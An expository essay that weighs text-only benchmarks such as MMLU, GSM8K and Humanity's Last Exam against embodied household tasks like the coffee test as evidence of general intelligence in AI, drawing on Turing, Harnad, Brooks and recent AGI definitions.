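# Text-only benchmarks and embodied tasks as measures of general intelligence in AI

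## Two ways of testing for general intelligence

Researchers test how general an AI system's abilities are in two main ways. They can give it written problems and mark the answers, or they can give it a task in a physical place, such as a kitchen, and observe how it does. As of December 2026, the two methods give very different impressions of what AI can do.

Mathematics shows how far AI has come on text-only tasks. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reported that he made it with the AI model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified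 the statement and the proof as correct.

In *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University wrote that no robot system can reliably do the whole job of household laundry, which includes carrying the basket, sorting the clothes, running the wash, and hanging, folding and ironing everything. Robots can do parts of the job. In *Robots are finally folding towels*, DeGeurin (2026) described a machine from the French startup Gobano Robotics that did one task with one kind of object. It folded white towels for 18 hours in an industrial laundry, with 99.5% success by the company's own count.

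Written tests became the default for AI partly because of how schools tested people. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, trace the preference to the early twentieth century, when schools adopted the intelligence-testing methods of Charles Spearman and of Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon in a form that valued written answers to preset questions. This preference later shaped how people built and judged AI. Convenience surely helped too, since written tests are easy to mark and anyone can repeat them.

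### The main terms

A **text-only benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks that a system receives and answers entirely in writing, with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, is a well-known example. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks GSM8K into the ability being tested (multi-step mathematical reasoning), the task used to test it (giving short answers to word problems) and the metric (whether the answer exactly matches the correct one).

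A test's weak point is usually its **construct validity**, the degree to which it measures the ability that its makers claim it measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is poor evidence that a system can handle awkward numbers. Of the 445 benchmark articles they reviewed, only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that AI researchers mostly report a good score on a mathematics benchmark as if it were mathematical ability itself.

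*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked them. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more closely than with a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not. This might mean that one broad ability lies behind all the scores, or that the tests resemble each other in form. In some cases, benchmarks with a similar design did agree more closely than benchmarks on the same subject. Every task in the study was a single exchange, so the result cannot show whether the common factor, whatever it is, would help with embodied tasks, such as work in a kitchen.

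A benchmark is **saturated** when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic and professional subjects, is now saturated. Several leading models score above 90 on it, and developers of newer models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have stopped reporting a score, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026).

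Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure saturation with an index. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty in that gap to get R. The index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the leading models become impossible to tell apart. Suppose the best model scores 92% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 90%. The method treats the test as having only 100 questions, the square root of the actual number, so that very large tests do not look artificially precise. The uncertainty is then about four percentage points, R is about 0.5 and the index is about 0.78, which falls in the "high" band.

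On this measure, 29 of the 60 text-only benchmarks in the study showed saturation. A high index does not always mean that models have mastered the task, because the leading models may all be stuck at the same mediocre score. Saturation is also not necessarily a defect. Akhtar and colleagues note that if the test was valid, the task can be considered solved.

An **embodied task**, such as loading a dishwasher, requires a system to sense and act in a physical or simulated place. Some writers define the term more narrowly. *Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026), for example, reserves it for observing, moving, communicating and interacting in a physical setting. Roboticists distinguish manipulation (handling objects with arms and grippers) from navigation (getting from place to place).

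**Transfer** is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. The research group Epoch AI describes a robot from the company Physical Intelligence that put a key into a lock and turned it, which is a very delicate movement. The robot lined up the key without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that the company had trained it on those particular locks, and it was not shown using any others. Written tests have a similar problem, since a model's training data may include the questions and answers.

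**General AI**, or AGI, is the loosest of these terms. Broadly, it means an AI system that can do most of what people can do, but published definitions differ on whether physical work counts. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, so whether a system that did only desk work could qualify depends on how one counts "most".

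*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from psychology and defines general AI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, including mathematics, memory and hearing, at 10% each. It leaves out motor skill and touch in order to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. The definition does not require a body, but it is not text-only, since the system has to see and hear.

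In Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework, physical ability makes a system more general but is not a precondition for AGI, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on that framework with a taxonomy of the human cognition that general AI should match. *Physical AI* (2026) sets the goal of "physical AGI", a system that acts reliably in the physical world and solves unfamiliar problems there, in many domains, about as well as capable people do. A machine could fully meet the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues and still fall far short of this one.

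### Four settings that people confuse

The same chore can turn up in quite different tests. The table follows a dishwasher through four of them.

| Setting | What the system receives | What it must produce | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | A written question | A written answer | Pick out from a list the items that a dishwasher would ruin |
| Text with images | A question and a photograph or video | A written answer | Look at a photo of a full rack and name the bowl that blocks the spray arm |
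| Simulated home | A view of a virtual kitchen that changes after each action | Actions for a virtual body | Find the dirty plates, load them and start the wash |
| Real robot in a real home | Live camera images, sometimes touch | Movements of real arms and grippers | Do the same with wet plates, in a kitchen that the robot has never seen |

Authors differ on whether a "language model benchmark" can include pictures. Akhtar and colleagues excluded every benchmark that uses images, while Bean and colleagues included tests for models that handle text and vision, so their percentages describe different collections of tests.

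A simulated home is a computer program that can test whether a system looks for the plates before it starts washing them. Researchers can repeat a trial thousands of times without breaking anything. Simulation is less useful for testing tasks that depend on touch. Epoch AI observes that it carries over to reality more reliably for navigation than for manipulation. Small errors also matter less in navigation, since a robot that is ten centimeters off can still cross a room but can't pick up a glass.

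A robot's work in a real home may not be a test of AI, because it may mostly reflect the skill of a remote human operator. In August 2026, CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reported that San Francisco residents could hire a humanoid robot from Tau Robotics for $30 an hour, in a pilot open to 1,000 households. A reporter tried the service for MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) and found that people at Tau's headquarters were operating the robot from a few miles away. Tau is open about this, and sets the price low to collect data. In its own assessments, Epoch AI counts only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control.

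An industrial laundry also differs from a home because its owner can arrange the work around the robot and keep it that way, whereas a family moves the furniture, buys different pans and leaves toys on the floor.

### What intelligence is, what a test shows, and what a system is good for

People who argue about these tests are often answering different questions, one of which is what intelligence is. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) defines it by four characteristics: motivation, prediction, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. On this view, a program without a body could have all four, as long as its symbols are grounded, which means they get their meaning from some reality outside themselves. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesizes the opposite, that general intelligence needs a body, in part because every agreed example of an intelligent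 agent has one. This pattern is suggestive, but every agreed example is also made of living cells, and the pattern alone cannot show which of the shared features matters.

We can ask what a test shows without settling any of this, because a chore can be good evidence of intelligence even if it is a poor definition of it. Hardly anyone would define intelligence as the ability to fold a shirt, since a person with paralyzed arms who can't do it is no less intelligent. But folding an unfamiliar shirt may well take some intelligence. The shirt may be inside out, one sleeve may be trapped under a towel, and the cloth changes shape at every touch, so a robot that merely replays a stored movement will fail. To succeed, a robot has to detect when something unexpected happens and adjust, which is why Fung thinks laundry reveals more than athletics does.

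Not every physical feat is good evidence of general intelligence. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 meters in 8.64 seconds, well under Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. Keeping its balance at that speed was a serious engineering problem, but the track was predictable and the goal was fixed.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would rather drop intelligence as a yardstick and measure generality, which they define as a model's expected performance across a whole range of tasks:

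E_G(M) = 𝔼_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

Here f_M(t) is how well model M does on task t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Q describes how likely each task is to come up. Much of the dispute over robots and written exams is about Q. A model that cannot lift a plate can get a perfect score if Q contains only written tasks, but not if Q follows what people do in an ordinary day. Dhar and colleagues sensibly ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but people who disagree about whether housework matters will also disagree about what is representative.

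A system can be useful without being generally intelligent. The towel-folding robot works at 68% of a human worker's pace but may still pay for itself because it doesn't need sleep or breaks. A broad cognitive score may also provide little information about jobs, and Hendrycks and colleagues caution that theirs does not directly predict automation. Dhar and colleagues found a similar gap among written tests, where the models that did best on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, were not always the ones people preferred on LMArena, a site where users compare models' answers.

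A forecast date for general AI is hard to interpret without knowing whether the test includes a physical task. Two people who expect the same progress can name dates many years apart if one is waiting for a system that passes written exams and the other for one that can also do the laundry. The forecasting site Metaculus has questions on general AI that differ in this way.

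## The argument for household tasks as a test

The best-known household test for AI is the coffee test, in which a robot has to enter a house it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. It comes from a 2007 interview with the Brazilian magazine IDG Now, in which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said that robots would each master a single task, but that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". Charcoal Design's blog post *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007) quotes the interview at length and disputes the prediction.

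Wozniak thought that making coffee draws on ten or twenty years of learning. A robot would have to reach the house, open the door properly, go back if it took a wrong turn, find the kitchen and spot something that might be a coffee machine. He thought nobody could program all of this, so a machine would have to learn it, partly by watching people make coffee. Assembly Magazine reported that he later challenged inventors to build a robot that could walk into his house in Silicon Valley and brew a perfect cup.

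Years earlier, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had proposed a much broader physical test in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991). In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Harnad objected that people can do far more than type, such as recognize, handle and describe real objects. His Total Turing Test therefore requires a robot, which need not look human, to do everything real people do in the world, in a way that people cannot distinguish from how a person does it.

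One of Harnad's reasons was that there are countless ways to program a single narrow skill, most of which have nothing to do with how minds work. He compared such programs to laws of motion that fit only some objects in some situations. The more abilities one system has to cover, the fewer designs will work. Another reason was what he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone who tried to learn a language from a dictionary alone would go from one unknown word to the next forever, unless some of the words already had meaning from experience. He argued that a machine's words likewise need to be grounded in seeing and handling things.

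Harnad also thought that a robot test could withstand an objection from the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined using a rulebook for Chinese symbols to write replies that would pass for a native speaker's, without understanding a word. Harnad pointed out that this argument fails for sight. If Searle gets only the symbols that a robot's sensors put out, he is not doing everything the robot does. If he does the sensors' work himself, he sees the objects.

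Harnad wanted to explain minds, and he conceded that no test of behavior can prove that a robot has one. Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the whirlwind*, found this inconsistent, because if behavior doesn't give even probable grounds for attributing thought, testing more behavior is no improvement. This is a serious problem for a test of consciousness, but it matters less for a test of general ability, since behavior can show ability.

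The roboticist Rodney Brooks was more interested in building intelligence than in testing for it. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis", which holds that an intelligent system must get its knowledge through sensors and express its goals through physical action. Most AI programs of the time received their facts ready-made. In a classic puzzle about a monkey that wants some bananas, the program got a description of boxes, bananas and what was above what. That description couldn't be used to tell whether the bananas were rotten. The programmer had already decided what to notice, which is a large part of the work. Brooks preferred robots that sense the world directly, because "the world is its own best model" and is always up to date.

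According to the abstract of a Brooks lecture hosted by the University of Manchester, Turing described a machine that would "roam the countryside" and learn from experience, but rejected the idea as impractical.

### The argument, premise by premise

These ideas combine into an argument for household tests:

1. General intelligence includes coping with unfamiliar situations.
2. Homes vary in ways that nobody can list in advance.
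3. A chore requires perception, planning, physical common sense, movement and recovery from errors, all together.
4. Written material cannot supply all of these.
5. Success in an unfamiliar home is therefore strong evidence of general intelligence.

This conclusion is the **weak embodiment claim**. The **strong embodiment claim** is that no system can be generally intelligent without a body. People often infer the strong claim from the weak one, but it doesn't follow. Similarly, passing a driving test is good evidence that someone can see, but many people who can't drive can also see.

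Probability gives a way to say how strong the evidence is. The strength of a pass is the ratio

P(pass | general) / P(pass | narrow)

which compares how often a generally intelligent system would pass with how often a narrow one would. Suppose that a general system with a good body would succeed in a strange kitchen 80% of the time, and a narrow system 2% of the time. The ratio is 40, so a pass should multiply the odds that the system is general by 40. Now suppose that the test takes place in the kitchen where the robot trained, and that the narrow system succeeds 70% of the time. The ratio drops to about 1.1, and a pass tells us almost nothing. The numbers are invented, but they show why the same cup of coffee can be strong evidence in one house and worthless in another.

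Few people would dispute the first premise, but physical skill can require less reasoning than it seems to. Pigeons can fly home from more than 100 kilometers away, and Pothos and Widdows note that we don't call an individual pigeon intelligent for it, just as we don't call a person intelligent for learning to walk or ride a bicycle. Evolution has given these abilities to nearly every member of each species. The objection works well against robot sprinting but less well against the coffee test, because an evolved ability like a pigeon's sense of direction would not help with working out how to use an unfamiliar coffee machine.

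Brooks wrote that an elephant has intelligence worth studying even though it does not play chess. In *Intelligence without reason*, he argued that human intelligence had precursors and that other animals today have much of this groundwork. But an elephant has this foundation without the rest of general intelligence, so a chore is a good test only to the extent that it also requires the robot to work out something new.

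The second premise is more open to attack. Charcoal Design's blogger replied to Wozniak that a robot does not need to learn what its programmers can learn for it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, never studied chess the way he did. The blogger thought the same approach could handle any task, however complex, "as long as we can fully understand the problem in advance". That condition is hard to meet in a kitchen. The rules of chess fit on a page, but things in a kitchen can be in unexpected places, such as coffee in the freezer or the only clean cup in the dishwasher.

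Kitchens are similar enough, however, that a robot might handle a new one without general intelligence. Most have a sink, a refrigerator and cupboards at familiar heights, and a company that trained its robot in thousands of them might cover most of what the next one contains. Herbert, a robot from Brooks's own laboratory, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from a wide variety of cluttered desks, though no one would call it generally intelligent. Fifteen simple behaviors controlled its arm, and none sent messages to the others. The arm started to search when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between the fingers.

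A coffee-making robot could be a specialist like Herbert, on a larger scale. The usual coffee test varies only the house, which rules out a machine that has memorized one kitchen but not one that can only make coffee. In a better test, someone other than the developers would choose both the house and the chore on the day, so that they could not prepare for either.

### Whether a failure is the gripper's fault

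The third premise, that a chore combines many abilities, explains why chores are so hard. If a job has ten steps and a robot succeeds at each one 95% of the time, it completes the whole job only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), assuming the steps are independent. If the robot detects half of its failures and gets one more try at each, its success rate per step rises to about 97.4% and its rate for the whole job to about 77%. A written test that marks each answer separately would not show whether a system can recover from its own mistakes.

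Household tasks test many abilities at once, so a failure does not reveal its cause. A robot may know what to do but fail because its gripper cannot hold a wet cup. The Queensland Brain Institute argues that bodies are not the main obstacle, because robots such as Boston Dynamics' Atlas are already agile enough for housework but are bad at making sense of the world. The roboticist Ken Goldberg also stresses perception. In the interview *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn't here yet*, he said that even two cameras do not give a robot a full map of where things are, while a person with one eye can clear a dinner table.

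In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) put more of the blame on robots' hands. He argued that humanoid robots will not become dexterous despite the hundreds of millions, perhaps billions, of dollars that investors are spending to train them. If he is right, many failures in kitchens will be better evidence of poor dexterity than of low intelligence.

The best reply to the gripper objection is to run a control in which a person operates the same robot through the same cameras and attempts the same chore, much as the remote workers at Tau Robotics do. If the person succeeds where the AI failed, the gripper was good enough. If the person fails too, the trial is poor evidence about the AI. Without a control, a pass is much more informative than a failure. Suppose a clumsy gripper cuts the general system's success rate from 80% to 10%, while the narrow system's stays at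 2%. A pass still multiplies the odds that the system is general by five, while a failure barely lowers them, multiplying them by 0.92 (90% divided by 98%).

A robot body also does not guarantee that a test measures all these abilities together. Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025), in *AI or Human?*, asked 34 people to judge whether an AI or a hidden person was operating a robot that answered questions and accepted packages. They were right in 71 of 136 trials (52%), which is no better than chance. Participants mostly guessed "AI" whoever was in charge, recognizing the AI in 53 of its 68 trials but mistaking the human for an AI in 50 of 68. The robot used the same movement software in both cases, so the test mainly compared what the two operators said and when they triggered an action. *React to This (RTT)* (2025) instead describes nonverbal versions of Turing's test based on gesture and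 on gaze.

### What writing can check in a strange kitchen

The fourth premise is easier to judge using a specific chore. The table lists what a machine has to work out in the coffee test and whether a text-only test could check each item.

| Step | What the machine must work out | Can a written test check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the order | A latte needs milk, and a black coffee doesn't | Yes |
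| Find the kitchen | Which door to try first and when to turn back | Partly: a question can describe the rooms, but then the robot does not have to discover them |
| Recognize the coffee maker | Whether the object on the counter is a pod machine, a stovetop pot or a vase | Hardly: a good description gives away the answer |
| Find the coffee and a cup | Where people usually keep them, and where to look next | Yes for the guess, no for the search |
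| Understand the machine | What the unlabeled buttons do and whether the tank has water | Partly |
| Plan the sequence | The cup goes under the outlet before the coffee flows | Yes |
| Grip, pour and press | How hard to squeeze, how far to tilt and when to stop | No |
| Recover from errors | That the coffee is missing the cup, and what to do about it | Yes for the remedy, no for noticing the problem |

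Much of the knowledge that household tasks require can be written down. *VLABench* (2024), a set of simulated robot tasks, includes coffee orders in which the robot has to infer what a person wants from what they say. For example, if someone asks for a sweet coffee to clear their mind, the robot has to infer that the coffee needs sugar. A language model can make that kind of inference from text alone.

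Photographs extend the range further. In *Being-0* (2025), a model wrote down its judgments of the scene while a humanoid robot fetched coffee in a laboratory. The model concluded from the gray patterned carpet and the coffee machine in the background that the robot was still in the laboratory. It also concluded that the robot had picked up the cup but still needed to get the coffee. A grader could check statements like these against the pictures without a robot.

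Writing is worst at capturing the step from a scene to its description, where Brooks thought much of the work lay. Tan and Jaiswal (2023) make a similar point in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, a position essay for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They argue that any sentence about a scene is one interpretation of it. For example, a reader told of "a room with toys on the floor" will assume the room is a mess. The sentence "pork belly can be eaten" leaves out the conditions that someone has cooked it and that the eater has no allergy or religious objection. A full list of the exceptions would be too long to use.

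This shows that a written question leaves out information, but a model that has read a great deal might still be able to fill the gaps, as people do when they read. A camera could also supply much of the missing information, so a body may not be necessary. The fourth premise is plainly true of gripping and pouring, but much less certain for physical common sense.

Tests on real robots can also leave out the difficult parts. *RobotAgentBench* (2026) includes a coffee-making task in which the cup and the beans are already at the machine. The robot places the cup, pours in the beans, puts the bag back, operates the machine and picks up the cup. This takes skill in handling objects, but the robot does not have to find a kitchen or guess which cupboard holds the cups. A written question about where to look for the coffee would test something this physical task does not.

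### Whether general intelligence needs a body

Tan and Jaiswal accept that AI can match people at many intellectual skills without a body, but argue that general intelligence as a whole cannot emerge that way. One reason they give is that a system cannot plan a feasible route through a building unless it understands what "feasible" means for its own body, including how much headroom it needs and how much weight the floor can bear. A child-sized robot and a truck-sized one would have to reach the same goal differently.

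Tan and Jaiswal address the objection that moving around is robotics, while general intelligence is about learning, planning and reasoning. They answer that one could exclude vision and language on the same grounds, until only abstract reasoning was left. They add that decades of AI research on pure reasoning showed that such abstractions remove the hardest parts of a problem. This is a fair warning against defining the problem too narrowly, but it doesn't show which abilities are essential. One could still define general intelligence to include vision and language but not motor skill, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

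They also predict that, because no agreed test for general AI exists, most discerning researchers will not be fully convinced until a system successfully controls a robot in uncontrolled, real-world conditions for a long time. This could come true even if those researchers were wrong to remain unconvinced. The prediction also rests partly on the failings of 2023 models, which made up facts and did badly on tests of common sense, and models have improved enormously since then.

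The most obvious objection to the strong claim is that people with severe paralysis are generally intelligent. Stephen Hawking did much of his physics while almost completely paralyzed and could not have made coffee in any kitchen. This counts against the strong claim if "having a body" means being able to do chores, but it doesn't affect the weak claim, which is about what a success shows.

The argument's defenders can reply that Hawking learned about the world with a working body when he was young, but people paralyzed from birth also learn and reason. Harnad faced a similar objection, that blind people have minds too. He answered that researchers should model the normal case before they model what happens when parts are missing. He also doubted that someone could lose every sense and still have a mind. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he argued that Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf,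 still had enough contact with the world through her other senses and her movements to give her words meaning.

This reply saves part of the argument by weakening the requirement from doing what people do with their bodies to having some contact with the world. Tan and Jaiswal's definition of embodiment is already broad in this way, since it covers sensing and acting in a virtual environment as well as a physical one. A system in a simulated home could meet it without touching a real cup. Broadening the definition makes the strong claim more plausible, but it also weakens the claim as a reason for insisting that the test involve a dishwasher.

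Language models have also made the claim harder to defend. Harnad wrote in *What It Feels Like To Hear Voices* (2008) that a system with only linguistic abilities was unlikely to pass even Turing's typed test. He required the machine to be indistinguishable from a lifelong pen pal, and no one has run a test that long. Even so, models that learned mostly from text now hold fluent conversations on almost any subject, which his argument would not lead one to expect. Pothos and Widdows likewise listed embodiment among the essential ingredients of humanity's greatest achievements, such as complex scientific theories. The following year, Levent Alpöge worked with Claude, a model with no robot body, to produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified. This counts against their view, though it is not a clean refutation because Alpöge guided the approach.

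### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox, described by the roboticist Hans Moravec in the 1980s, is that things people find easy, such as picking up a cup, can be very hard for machines, while things people find hard can be easy for them. As a later example, Tan and Jaiswal note that GPT-4 passed the bar exam, which most people could not do, while billions of people get around, find food and find shelter every day without thinking of it as an accomplishment.

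The usual explanation is evolutionary. Brooks noted that single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago. Humans invented writing less than 5,000 years ago, so it has existed for less than one part in 700,000 of the history of life. Brooks concluded that moving around and sensing a changing world well enough to survive was the harder problem, because it took up most of evolutionary history. He inferred that language and expert knowledge must be "rather simple" once those abilities are in place. On this view, language and expert knowledge feel difficult to us because they are recent, whereas sight and balance work without conscious effort.

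How long evolution took to produce something is only a rough guide to how hard it is to engineer. Evolution had no goal, and by Brooks's dates it also took about a billion years to get from single cells to photosynthetic plants. Brooks considered the possibility that progress sped up once evolution had symbols, so engineers could start with symbols and skip the rest. He rejected it because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own, which was reasonable evidence in 1990. Since then, however, machines have become excellent at language and mathematics while they still cannot do laundry. This fits Moravec's paradox very well, but it undermines Brooks's view that the physical abilities had to come first.

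A simpler explanation may be that machines have less training data for housework. People have written a vast amount about mathematics and law, but very little about how hard to squeeze a wet glass, and machines that learn from records will be better where the records are better. If this is part of the reason machines find housework difficult, the difficulty is weaker evidence of how much intelligence housework takes.

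Difficulty alone is a poor reason to treat a task as a test of intelligence. Hard tasks are useful in practice because AI systems do not yet score near the maximum on them. But a robot may fail to open a stuck jar because its motors are weak, and opening the jar would not show that it could reason. Brooks warned against a related mistake he called "puzzlitis", the habit of trying to prove generality with the most obscure case one can find. He thought robots should face problems that arise naturally in their surroundings. A missing coffee filter is a good example, because it occurs in real kitchens and the robot has to find a substitute or ask for help.

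A test chosen only because robots fail it would also lose its purpose once they pass, and roboticists disagree about when that will be. In March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the gap "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. Six months later Brooks predicted that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. If Huang is right, the missing filter will still be a fair test of whether a robot can improvise, even if most robots pass it.

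## The argument for testing through text alone

The case for testing machines through text goes back to 1950, when Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a guessing game played through typed messages. A judge questions a hidden man and woman and tries to tell which is which. Turing asked whether the judge would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

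Turing had the players type their answers mainly because this draws a "fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual abilities, though it also stops their voices from giving them away. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial skin, even if someone could make such a material. He did not want to mark a machine down for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a person for losing a race against an airplane. The players can boast about their strength as much as they like, but the interrogator can't ask for a demonstration.

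Typed questions can also cover almost any subject. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and a sum. The player declines to write the sonnet, then spends 30 seconds on the sum and gets it wrong by 100, as a person might.

A typed test doesn't completely separate intellect from perception, because a typed question can be about something people learn by sight. Turing seems to have noticed this. He guessed that about a billion binary digits of storage would be enough to play the imitation game well, "at any rate against a blind man", and he thought that the brain used most of its storage for visual impressions. Even with questions about visual knowledge, a typed test can't check whether the machine sees.

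Turing did not think a machine needed a normal body to learn. He pointed out that Helen Keller got an education because she and her teacher could communicate with each other. But he was unsure whether it was best to start with an abstract activity such as chess or to give a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English. He thought researchers should try both.

### The modern case

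Today's argument for written tests has four premises:

- People can put much of their knowledge and reasoning into words.
- Written tests are cheap and repeatable, and people can take them too.
- A robot body adds failures that have nothing to do with thinking.
- Much of what people expect AI to change is not physical work.

The range of existing exams supports the premise that text can express much of human knowledge. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of graduate-level problems in subjects from mathematics to the humanities (University of Sydney, 2026). Text does not capture some knowledge, however, such as how to grip and pour in the coffee test.

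Text-only tests are much faster to run than physical tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) put 544 questions to each of 18 models six times, for a total of 58,752 attempts. If each attempt had been a ten-minute chore, one robot working day and night would have needed more than 13 months.

Language models' test results are hard to compare with people's. A model receives text directly, without having to pick out letters and words by eye, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* treats this as an easier version of reading. Tools also complicate the comparison. A model that looks up a historical date demonstrates search rather than memory, so people taking the same test need the same tools.

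The premise about hardware is the gripper objection again, and it is a good reason to distrust a robot's failures. But written tests are noisy too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, in which 16 had official answers that were wrong or physically impossible. A perfect physicist would score about 84% on those 99 questions. Researchers can easily correct a bad answer key and mark the old answers again, which they can't do when a robot drops a cup.

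Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Position* that an AI as good as a typical skilled adult at most non-physical tasks could bring rapid social change. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, also uses a non-physical definition of general AI. The possibility of rapid social change is a good reason to watch for such a system, but it concerns the system's effects rather than its intelligence. Some effects would also require a body. Hendrycks and colleagues include physical tasks in "Replacement AI", their separate term for AI that makes human labor economically obsolete.

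Only the premise about knowledge directly concerns what intelligence involves. The others are reasons a written test is practical, easier to interpret or relevant to the economy.

### Definitions of general AI that leave out the body

"Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper by Morris and colleagues, rates AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A "Competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A system counts as general at a given level if it reaches that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper rated ChatGPT as "Emerging", one level below Competent, as of September 2023.

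Morris and colleagues give two considerations for leaving physical tasks out of the requirement: most existing definitions do so, and physical abilities seem to lag behind other abilities. They allow that a system might need a body to learn enough about the world. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) calls the exclusion "unexplained" and argues that physical tasks look no harder to turn into tests than other tasks, and that ranking the mental above the physical is a value judgment. "Unexplained" is a little harsh, but the criticism is mostly right. If physical abilities lag behind, leaving out physical tasks makes general AI easier to reach, but the lag doesn't show that those tasks are inessential.

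The table compares this framework with two later ones.

| Framework | Standard | What it leaves out | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | For Competent AGI, at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks | Physical tasks as a requirement, though they add to generality | Most definitions focus on non-physical tasks, and physical abilities lag |
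| A Definition of AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | The range and proficiency of a well-educated adult, scored out of 100% | Motor skill and touch | To measure the mind and not its equipment |
| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* | A profile of ten faculties, compared with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school | Detailed treatment of touch, smell and temperature | Their importance for intelligence is unclear |

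*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also comes from Google DeepMind, but it lists control of a body or robot among the abilities to assess, along with speech and computer use. It separates deciding which action to take from carrying it out. That distinction is useful for household tests, where a robot may choose the right cup and then drop it.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten components from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on about a century of test results. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that one version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities, and that the Hendrycks definition drops six physical or sensory ones, among them smell, touch and bodily movement. The theory's long record therefore supports the ten that remain, but it can't justify dropping the other six.

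The definition still includes some physical content. In one sample question, the system sees a suitcase and must identify the path the zipper should follow to close it. This tests whether the system understands the task without requiring it to close the suitcase. In another question, the system must draw as many circles as it can with a mouse in 20 seconds.

The definition's weights also show how much a text-only test would miss. Vision counts for 10 points out of 100, hearing and voice for another 10, and remembering images and sounds for about 8. A system that handled only text could therefore score at most about 72 points.

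GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 points out of 10 for vision. The project page by Hendrycks and colleagues lists no later model, and GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so its score is a poor guide to the best systems of December 2026.

A single percentage can also hide a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but has no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the scores, because strength in one area can then make up for a total lack of ability in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, would give that system zero. The ordinary average is too generous to such a system, but zero seems too low, because the system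 could still do a lot of useful work.

### Leaked answers and vanishing difficulty

The biggest practical weakness of a written test is that it is easy to copy. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI companies sometimes train on material identical or very similar to the test. They suggest rewording the questions to see whether the score drops. Another defense is to keep questions secret, which is why Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544.

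Testers have to keep replacing saturated benchmarks. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, removed three widely used tests from its main index after the best models had largely mastered them.

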